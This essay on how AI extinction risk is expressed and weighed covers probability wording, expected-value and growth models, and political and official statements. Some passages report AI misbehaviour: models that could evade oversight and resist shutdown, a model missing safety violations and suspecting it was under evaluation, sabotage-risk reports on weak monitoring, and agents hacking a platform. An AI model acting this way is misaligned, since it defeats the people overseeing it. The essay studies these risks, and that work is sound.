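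Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares how people react to the same estimate of AI catastrophe given as a percentage, as odds and in words. It would be easy to run. Researchers could tell one group that an expert puts the chance at 10%, another that it is one in ten, and a third that it is unlikely but possible, then ask all three what they understood and which policies they would support.

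The Harvard answer sheet shows how much could depend on the choice. It labelled 5–20% "unlikely" and anything below 5% "very unlikely or impossible". On that scale, Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% makes human extinction "unlikely". "Up to a one-in-five chance that everyone dies" is also a fair description of his estimate, but few listeners would think the two descriptions were the same forecast.

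Until someone runs the experiment, a communicator can reduce the risk of misleading people by also stating the probability that the event won't happen, for example "about a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, and so a 90% chance that it doesn't happen in that time". The communicator can also test the sentence on a few people outside the field by asking them to restate what would happen, by when and how likely it is. If they answer "experts say AI will kill us by 2036", the sentence needs rewriting.

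## Weighing probability against magnitude

Someone who understands "a 10% chance of extinction within ten years" still has to decide what to do about it. That decision depends on how bad the outcome would be and on what people would have to give up to make it less likely.

The usual way to combine probability and magnitude is expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Gowers uses it to argue that mathematicians should work on AI safety. He writes that if they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. About 8.2 billion people are alive, and 0.1% of that is 8.2 million.

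The sum is right if 0.1% means 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. If the mathematicians removed only a thousandth of a 10% risk, leaving 9.99%, they would save 820,000 lives in expectation. Neither figure is a forecast. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points means a 99.9% chance that the work makes no difference to whether humanity survives and a 0.1% chance that it saves everyone. This has the same expected value as saving 8.2 million people for certain, though many people would prefer the certainty.

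### What a small reduction is worth

Governments compare lives with money using the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay for small reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. This is the current US figure, from the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated).

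At that value, cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $14,200 to each American, or about $4.8 trillion to 340 million of them. Even counting only American lives, a safety programme that cost the United States $500 billion would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.01 percentage points. People who put the total risk at 10% and at 1% could both support the programme, but someone who puts it at 0.005% could not, because removing all of that risk would be worth less than the programme costs.

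Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis of this kind already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, including nuclear wars and pandemics. Their argument assumes that spending reduces the risk, and the economist Charles Jones has calculated how much depends on that assumption.

### How much to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product, through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. At a value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than the $85,000 that the economy produces per person in a year.

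Jones's central case assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, with the danger arriving after ten years. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under those assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year for the decade, or about $13,400 per person per year. This would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

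| Change to the central case | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

The best level of spending can also fall to zero if the risk is 0.1%, or if money is five times less effective than in the central case, because even the first dollar would then do more good elsewhere. Jones ran the model ten million times with randomly varied assumptions. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs. These results depend on the ranges he chose, so they don't mean there is a one-in-three chance that spending is pointless. The most uncertain input is how much spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

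### Growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma*, an earlier paper by Jones (2023), takes up the harder question of whether to use dangerous AI at all. In its simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. Jones says he made up the risk figures.

In this model, another year of AI is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption. Ten is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. A year of life in the United States is currently worth about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so this ratio rises towards ten, and they should stop using AI when it gets there.

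How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, which economists call logarithmic utility, people should use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer if they survive. A more cautious assumption, common in economics, is that well-being has a ceiling, however much people consume. In that case, they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ten becomes five, which is below six, and they should never start.

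Jones's second model assumes that ordinary growth would be 2% a year without AI, and that all the danger comes at the moment people adopt AI. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| How quickly extra consumption loses value | AI only speeds up growth | AI also doubles life expectancy to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (close to logarithmic) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 29% |
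| Faster still | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives justify far more risk than wealth does, because the gain from longer lives and the loss from extinction are both measured in years of life. Even infinite consumption would raise the justifiable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%. A speaker who argues that AI's benefits justify a 10% risk therefore has a much better case if those benefits are medical, provided AI would deliver them.

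Neither model lets people make AI safer before they use it. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's work to include a pause. Houlden later found that a coding error had hidden some cases in which pausing was best.

### The cost of delay

Nick Bostrom thinks life expectancy could rise far beyond 200 years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he points out that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, and that superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He therefore compares developing it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal" rather than to Russian roulette.

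People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If everyone permanently had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live another 1,400 years on average. Suppose launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, and otherwise gives everyone that death rate. Launching it then raises average remaining life if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

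The 97% cut-off comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. It would be 33% if AI added only 20 years of life, and 20% if AI added ten. Ten years is the difference between the expert panel's forecasts of American life expectancy in 2100 under slow and rapid progress.

People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. By Bostrom's formula, people alive today do best to launch once the risk has fallen to about 19%. Waiting another year at that point would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of the population would die that year when they would otherwise have survived the launch. That means waiting about nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and launching at once if it starts at 10%. Bostrom says his models don't imply any particular policy. His own rough advice is to move quickly towards very capable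 AI and then perhaps pause briefly before putting it to full use.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled, and in *Full speed ahead!* he complains that Bostrom leaves out future generations, most of what people care about, and any mention of their consent. A survey of 933 Australians supports his point about what people care about. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, and that 80% supported a ten-year delay that cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%.

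On Bostrom's assumptions, that delay isn't worthwhile. Launching at a 5% risk would give people an average of 1,330 more years of life, while waiting ten years would give them about 1,094. The two choices are roughly equal only if AI adds about ten years of life. The Australians may doubt that AI would make anyone live for centuries, or they may also care whether humanity survives, which these averages don't measure. Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of a tenth of the population, although many people think extinction is worse.

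### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom's calculation covers only people who are already alive. Over two decades earlier, in *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered the vast number of people who might live in the future and concluded that utilitarians should aim to make technological development as safe as possible, not as fast as possible.

Whether delaying AI does more good than harm can depend on whether future lives are counted. Suppose, hypothetically, that a ten-year delay cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The delay would also lead to at most 620 million deaths, assuming AI would have prevented every death in that time. Counting only the 8.2 billion people alive, the lower risk saves 82 million lives in expectation, so the delay does more harm than good. If extinction would also prevent a trillion future lives, the lower risk saves about ten billion,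 and the delay does far more good than harm. The two effects balance if extinction would mean the loss of 62 billion lives, roughly everyone alive plus the next four centuries of births at today's rate.

Giving the future more weight doesn't always favour caution, though. In one version of Jones's model, AI brings infinite consumption. If AI does not affect death rates, caring almost as much about the distant future as about the present lowers the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves death rates, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%. The acceptable risk rises because births continue at the same rate while people live longer, so a successful launch leads to a much larger population, and Jones's measure of welfare adds up everybody's well-being.

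Philosophers have long disputed whether anyone is harmed by never being born. Shulman and Thornley see a political problem too, because the argument from future generations implies that people today should reduce the risk even if it requires extreme sacrifices from them. They conclude that democratic governments can't base their policy on that argument. Someone addressing a legislature can leave the argument out, since the safety programme above was worth $500 billion counting only American lives.

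### Aircraft, reactors and medicines

Noetel's survey also found that 94% of Australians expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. He puts the risk of death at one in 30 million per flight and says expert forecasts imply that AI is at least 4,000 times as dangerous. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, so 4,000 times as many deaths would be 600,000 a year, equivalent to about five large airliners crashing every day.

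Comparing extinction risk with the risks of flying or nuclear power requires matching units, such as probability per year. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years gives each person about a 1% chance of dying from it each year. Someone would have to take more than 300,000 flights a year to run the same risk by flying. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. A yearly risk of 1% is about a hundred times as high, and most core-damage accidents would kill few people or none.

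The acceptable risk of a medicine or operation depends on how ill the patient is. A person with a fatal heart condition might sensibly accept a 10% chance of dying in an operation, but no regulator would approve a headache pill that killed one user in ten. Bostrom's comparison with surgery fits individual people, who are all mortal, better than it fits humanity as a whole, which has no known fatal illness.

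The aviation rate is a count, while the figure for AI is expert judgment. We can fairly say that if the experts are roughly right, AI is far more dangerous than anything the public knowingly accepts. Saying that AI is 4,000 times as dangerous as flying is misleading, because it implies that both risks were counted. The comparison is also fair when it concerns the burden of proof, since an aircraft maker has to show that a new model is safe before it carries passengers, rather than leaving others to prove that it will crash.

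Consent makes the comparison less favourable to AI, because nobody can opt out of the risk the way a passenger can refuse a flight or a patient can refuse treatment. People who live near a reactor at least have a government that licensed it. Haggstrom thinks requiring unanimous consent would be too demanding, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

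Who benefits also matters. A surgery patient both takes the risk and gets the cure. With AI, Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, while the young and comfortable have less to lose by waiting. A company's shareholders might gain a great deal while bearing no more of the extinction risk than anyone else. A single acceptable percentage for the whole world doesn't account for these conflicts of interest.

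### Pascal's mugging

Expected value can produce absurd results when the stakes have no limit. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him double tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer, eventually to 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. However unlikely Pascal thinks the mugger is to keep his word, a big enough promise makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

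Critics suspect that warnings about AI work in the same way, with extinction as a stake so large that the probability hardly matters. Their criticism would be reasonable if the risk were one in a trillion. Counting only people alive today, removing that risk would save 0.0082 lives in expectation, which at $14.2 million each is worth about $116,000 to the whole world. To make it humanity's top priority, someone would have to count an enormous number of future lives as well. If that number were 10^40, the same reduction would save 10^28 lives in expectation. Nobody can check either the probability or the number of lives, and the probability could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

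If the probability is one in ten, the expected loss is 820 million people who are alive now, without counting any future lives. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely prevent or insure against one-in-a-million risks, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is 3,800 times as high. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* imagines asking people who develop malaria vaccines or electric aircraft whether their technology will kill everyone. They would find the question ridiculous, whereas Hubinger and some others who build AI say that AI might.

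The objection is stronger against claims about what one person can achieve. The probability of extinction could be 10% while a particular donation has only a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it. Wiblin (2012) replies in *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either* that people happily vote and campaign despite a tiny chance of changing the result. But voters can estimate that chance from past elections and know which candidate their vote helps, whereas donors to AI safety have no such record and might even fund work that makes things worse.

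Haggstrom quotes a 2013 claim by Bostrom that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Among people alive today, that reduction would save 82 lives in expectation, so nearly all of the claimed value lies in the distant future. Haggstrom has long been uneasy about politicians taking such claims literally, and the comparison with the mugger is fair for such claims. One remedy is to cap how much any outcome can count, as Jones's more cautious models do for consumption.

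### Precaution

Some people prefer a precautionary rule to multiplying probability by magnitude. The rule requires action against a grave harm once it is plausible, without waiting for a reliable probability. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* describes a strong version, in which any risk of infinite loss above some threshold of plausibility counts as infinitely bad, so people must act against it. The threshold excludes implausible threats like Pascal's mugging, and perhaps also the old fear that a particle collider would create a black hole and swallow the Earth.

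The rule suits people who agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of extinction but who still think the danger is real. It also takes into account that extinction, unlike a delay, can't be reversed.

A strict precautionary rule has a weakness, which is that leaving AI unbuilt could be catastrophic too. Suppose an engineered pandemic could plausibly wipe out humanity, and advanced AI could plausibly stop it. The rule would then forbid both building AI and not building it. To choose, people would have to judge which catastrophe is likelier, and the rule was meant to make that judgement unnecessary. Treating the loss as infinite also makes a 1% risk as bad as a 50% one, so the rule gives no reason to prefer a measure that halves the danger over one that barely changes it.

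Precautions can also backfire. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause on AI could do so. Development could move to less scrupulous organisations, hardware could keep improving during the pause so that AI advances suddenly when it ends, or a temporary pause could become permanent. The list is a reason to design a pause carefully, but because he gives no probabilities, it doesn't establish that pausing would be worse than carrying on.

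A more modest form of precaution would make the length of the wait depend on evidence. Bostrom models this with repeated safety tests. In his model, launching early if a system keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing is the best policy, and does better than any launch date fixed in advance. It helps only if the people in charge are willing to delay after a failed test. The tests in the model also can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, so even after a series of passes, somebody would have to decide whether the benefits justified a risk of that size.

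## Using the risk in laws, speeches and official reports

Politicians seldom use a number when they decide how much risk from AI a country accepts. In bills and speeches, they usually replace a researcher's percentage with words of possibility, such as "could" and "potential", or with a principle, such as that humans must stay in control. One way to see how much the probability matters to an argument is to halve it. If a speaker who put the risk at 10% learned that it was 5%, the proposal might have to change, or it might stand as before.

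### From the Senate to Bletchley and Paris

In May 2023 Sam Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's 2015 remark about the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman replied about jobs, and Gary Marcus, who was also testifying, told the senators that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then said he most feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". In July Dario Amodei warned the same subcommittee of a "substantial risk" that within two or three years AI would help many more people carry out large biological attacks. A senator could have taken "substantial" to mean 5% or 50%.

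That November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. It refers to the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" and to problems of control. A government that put the risk at 0.1% could sign this as easily as one that put it at 20%. The wording made agreement possible but left open how much anyone should do about the risk.

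At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The US administration had changed by then, but nobody had shown that the risk of losing control over AI had fallen.

### "Safe than sorry"

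Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. On 2 December, Sanders told the Senate that AI is a national emergency. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) explains that only the president can formally declare one, so the speech changed no law. The bill hasn't advanced since it went to a Senate committee in September.

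Sanders told the Senate there was "a real possibility that AI could escape human control" and threaten humanity's existence. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) also quotes him admitting that the experts' fears may be misplaced, then adding, "I would rather be safe than sorry." Several of the experts he cites have published percentages, but his argument doesn't depend on them. Anyone who accepts it at a 10% risk will accept it at 5%, and probably at 1%. He can therefore avoid disputes over p(doom), but he also gives no point at which the risk would be too small to justify a ban, which is a general weakness of precautionary arguments.

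His comparisons are less careful. He pointed out that the authorities would investigate a toy that killed children and close a restaurant that made its customers sick. Those harms have already happened and can be counted, whereas human extinction is a forecast. Casar's complaint that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck" is stronger, because AI's ordinary harms would be enough to justify inspection even if the chance of extinction were zero.

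*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence by what a system can do and gives no probability. The definition covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, AI that people could easily modify to do so, and AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Three weeks earlier, the announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, had described systems that "surpass" human intelligence. Because the bill says "match", a court might conclude that the ban covers existing models, which already match people at a broad range of tasks.

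The second half of the definition brings back uncertainty. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a new model could overthrow a government. The summary sets no standard of proof, so a regulator would have to decide whether 20% is enough. Anyone who breaks the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

Repeatedly halving the estimated risk would weaken the case for some parts of the bill sooner than others. The pause on advanced AI ends once a new federal regulator has rules in place, so even a fairly small risk could justify it. The ban on superintelligence is permanent and would stand until Congress repealed it, even if researchers one day showed that the danger was close to zero. The prohibition in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, by contrast, comes with conditions for lifting it.

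Scher and colleagues centre their case for a halt on a comparison between a 10% chance of extinction and the risks that the nuclear industry guards against. Those risks are hundreds of times less likely, so the argument would still hold if the chance of extinction were 5%. The 10% figure would have to be halved about eight times to match the nuclear risks, and even then extinction would be far worse than a nuclear accident.

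### What the midterms showed

In his December speech, Sanders also claimed public support. Giella reports that in November voters helped pass 46 of 47 measures restricting the development of data centres, which house the computers that run AI. Sanders called this "an unmistakable message".

It was a clear message about data centres. People can oppose one because of electricity bills or noise without having any view on superintelligence, and Axios noted in September that Americans had soured on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream topic. Sanders had linked the two issues himself in March, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by his office, justified the proposal by citing "the safety of humanity". A politician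 who links the issues can count every vote against a data centre as a sign of concern about extinction, but the voters may not have meant it that way.

Six weeks before the elections, Sanders was still telling candidates that they had "got to start talking about it now" (Wu 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, expects existential risk to be the next political fight over AI, in the run-up to the 2028 presidential election. She mentions that Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, has backed proposals similar to Sanders's. His victory shows that a candidate can back such proposals and win, but nobody has shown that backing them won him votes.

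### Burnham's principle

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", at which AI could improve itself without human direction. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives his core principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would have four guardrails:

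- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

Burnham added that it was not "all doom", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

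Halving the probability of catastrophe wouldn't weaken the principle that humans should keep control of AI, since hardly anybody thinks they should lose it. But it would make action less urgent. Burnham said the world couldn't wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027, and that claim depends on self-improving AI being close. If such AI were half as likely to arrive in the next two years, there would be less reason to hurry, though guardrails would be just as desirable.

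A principle that everyone accepts can hide a disagreement about how much risk to take. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the day before Burnham spoke, Britain's AI Security Institute had written to him that nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI model will always do what its developers want. So no model on the market fully meets the first guardrail. Burnham did not propose to withdraw them all, so he must think some shortfall in control is acceptable, but he hasn't said how much. Ministers had talked about control for some time before November, but the claim that time was short was new. In a House of Lords debate in January, published in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), the government promised up to £15 million for research to keep advanced AI "controllable and reliable".

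### Washington, Beijing and Brussels

On 8 September, the day of Coxon's resignation thread, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." Axios also quotes him as saying that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Vance had asked in a May 2025 interview whether a pause would leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

Bessent's argument rests on a prediction about China and on the size of the loss if America falls behind. If China carried on and made an American pause useless, the pause would be useless whether the chance of catastrophe was 5% or 20%. The more important probability here is the chance that China would refuse a joint pause, for which Bessent gave no figure. Someone who lowered their estimate of it from 90% to 45% would have a much better reason to negotiate than someone who only raised their p(doom).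 Bessent's "nothing else matters" also works like the extreme stakes in Pascal's mugging, because it makes losing the race seem so bad that no danger from racing could count. Human extinction would matter too, and winning the race would not spare America from it.

Others in the administration have used much darker language. In an August letter to three AI company chiefs, reported by Common Dreams, Sanders quoted the head of the CIA as calling AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". Sanders took this as a reason to stop. But governments have responded to nuclear weapons both by limiting them and by racing to build more, so the comparison supports neither policy unless the speaker explains which response should apply to AI.

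Chinese officials also combine control with development. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car whose driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. A safety framework that a Chinese standards committee published in 2024 lists the risk that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans, but gives no probability. Xi Jinping has called for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable", which in Chinese policy also covers the state's control over what AI tells people. As with Burnham's principle, halving the risk wouldn't change these positions. The statements don't refute Bessent, since none includes an offer to pause, but they show that Chinese officials recognise the danger that an agreement would have to address.

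The European Union's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The Act's code of practice names loss of control as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. Developers that sign the code estimate the risk, in numbers or in words, and compare it with limits they set themselves. The estimate can directly affect what a developer may do, since halving it could make an unacceptable model acceptable, unless the regulator disagrees.

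European leaders' speeches have shifted from the risk of extinction towards competition. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction to the European Parliament. In Paris in 2025 she said the AI race was far from over and announced a plan to raise €200 billion of investment. By late 2026 an EU envoy was warning that Europe had only 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to a headline in The Straits Times.

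### Why official reports give no figure

The AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and suspected in 85% of runs that someone was examining it. The letter also cites Anthropic's figure that AI led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The institute's directors gave no figure for the main question, whether AI will outrun people's ability to control it. They wrote only that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that it could.

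This division is reasonable, because the institute counted the missed violations and nobody can count losses of control over superintelligence. But "could" is compatible with almost any probability, and "highly uncertain" may mean a firm estimate of 10% or a range from 1% to 90%. Burnham needed to know which was meant, because the two call for different amounts of preparation and further research.

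The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had more time and many more authors. The governments at Bletchley commissioned the series, and over 100 experts, chaired by Bengio, contributed to this edition. Its advisory panel has members nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The experts had full discretion over the content, and according to the Australian government's page on the report, it makes no specific policy recommendations.

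Bengio and his co-authors explain that people might lose control of AI systems that learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. They caution that experts' views on the likelihood "vary widely", in Inside Privacy's summary. They found early signs of these abilities in existing systems but judged that those systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios repeated that judgement in September, but it dates from February 2026, before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and before GPT-6, so it is weak evidence about the systems people were using by the end of the year.

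There were good reasons to leave a single probability out of the report. The 2025 edition had said that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but wanted action because it would be so severe. If three such experts said 0.1%, 10% and 70%, the average would be about 27%, which none of them believes. Readers would still have quoted it as the scientific consensus, and governments might have treated it as a policy recommendation, which the report was not meant to make.

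Even so, "vary widely" would be more informative with a range from a named survey, which would show how widely without endorsing any figure in it. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, nine in ten answers to the general question about extinction and disempowerment lay between 0% and 70%. Better estimates may come, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk among the subjects that need more research.

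### What "low" can hide

AI companies also describe the risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) reports a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models taking misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that this means the models pose no "significant risk" of such actions, but "significant" is also undefined.

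In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", while noting that the evidence might still support "very low". Without numbers, readers can't tell how much the risk rose. It might have gone from 0.01% to 0.1%, a tenfold rise, or from 1% to 2%.

METR reviewed this claim in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or training. The risk could therefore rise as models become more capable. Similarly, a bank may be safe today because the local burglars are unskilled, but it will be less safe than a bank with a good vault if those burglars improve quickly.

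METR also called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. So "low" was closer to a best guess than to a measurement. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful outside reader of the August report could therefore have overestimated the monitoring.

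A rating of "low" also doesn't show how the risk adds up over time. Anthropic published these reports in February and August 2026, about six months apart. Suppose a company kept to that schedule for ten years and truthfully rated the risk "low" in all twenty reports. If "low" meant a 1% chance of catastrophe in each six-month period, the chance over the ten years would be about 18%, higher than Hubinger's 10%. If "low" meant 0.1%, the chance would be about 2%.

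### Kent's colleagues and the climate panel

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked one of them, the historian Sherman Kent, what the phrase meant. Kent said the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had thought they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

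Kent told this story in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, where he proposed fixed meanings for such words, with "probable" meaning 75%, give or take 12 points. Some of his fellow analysts, whom he called "poets", resisted. Nobody has asked senators what they understood by Sanders's "real possibility", but there is no reason to expect them to agree more closely than Kent's colleagues did.

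The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has for years used a defined scale for describing probability. "Likely" means at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues asked 223 people what they took these words to mean in sentences from the panel's reports. People gave probabilities much closer to 50% than the panel intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely", even when they could consult the panel's definitions. Their interpretations also varied with their views on climate change. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside each word, interpretations moved closer to the official ones. A later study in 24 countries found the same pattern.

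This is good evidence against putting the definitions only in an appendix. The same problem could also affect reports on AI, since concern about AI in the United States increasingly follows party lines. Two voters who disagree about AI might read the same "low" in an official report and each think it confirms their opinion.

### A defined scale for AI

British intelligence analysts have their own scale, on which "a realistic possibility" means 40% to just under 50%. By that standard, Sanders's "real possibility" would be close to an even chance of losing control of AI. The table applies both scales to estimates from earlier sections.

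| Estimate | Figure | Climate panel's word | British intelligence word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in 2022: AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Exceptionally unlikely | Remote chance |
| Median AI researcher in 2023: extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | Very unlikely | Remote chance |
| Expert panel in 2026: AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely |
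| Summit attendees in 2026: extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Expert panel in 2026: AI-driven disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | 62% | About as likely as not | Likely |

The scales' terms are accurate but can mislead. A 25% estimate from people who run organisations to prevent human extinction counts as "unlikely", which sounds reassuring. The British scale uses the same phrase for 0.4% and 5%. That difference seldom matters for events like droughts and invasions, for which the scales were mainly made, but it matters a great deal for human extinction.

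A scale for AI would therefore need more steps at the bottom. Britain's National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies, already has two low bands. The lowest is for a chance below 0.2% over the assessment period, which is five years for most accidents, and the next runs from 0.2% to 1%. The expert panel's estimate of 0.3% for a global catastrophe by 2030 would fall in the second band, and halving it would move it to the first. But the register treats AI as a chronic risk and gives it no score. Its scale for harm also needs more levels at the top, because the highest starts at just over 1,000 deaths, so an accident that killed 1,500 people would get the same score for deaths as a catastrophe that killed 800 million.

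The climate panel also rates its confidence in the evidence separately from the likelihood, and it normally uses the likelihood words only for findings in which it has high confidence. Applied strictly to AI, that rule would exclude almost every figure in the table. A more useful version would allow a rough range but require the confidence rating beside it. Anthropic could then have written something like "low (0.1% to 1% in the next six months), low confidence, mainly because our models are not yet capable enough". Those figures are invented, but readers would have learned from a sentence in that form most of what they otherwise had to learn from METR, and they could have checked in the next report whether the range had changed.
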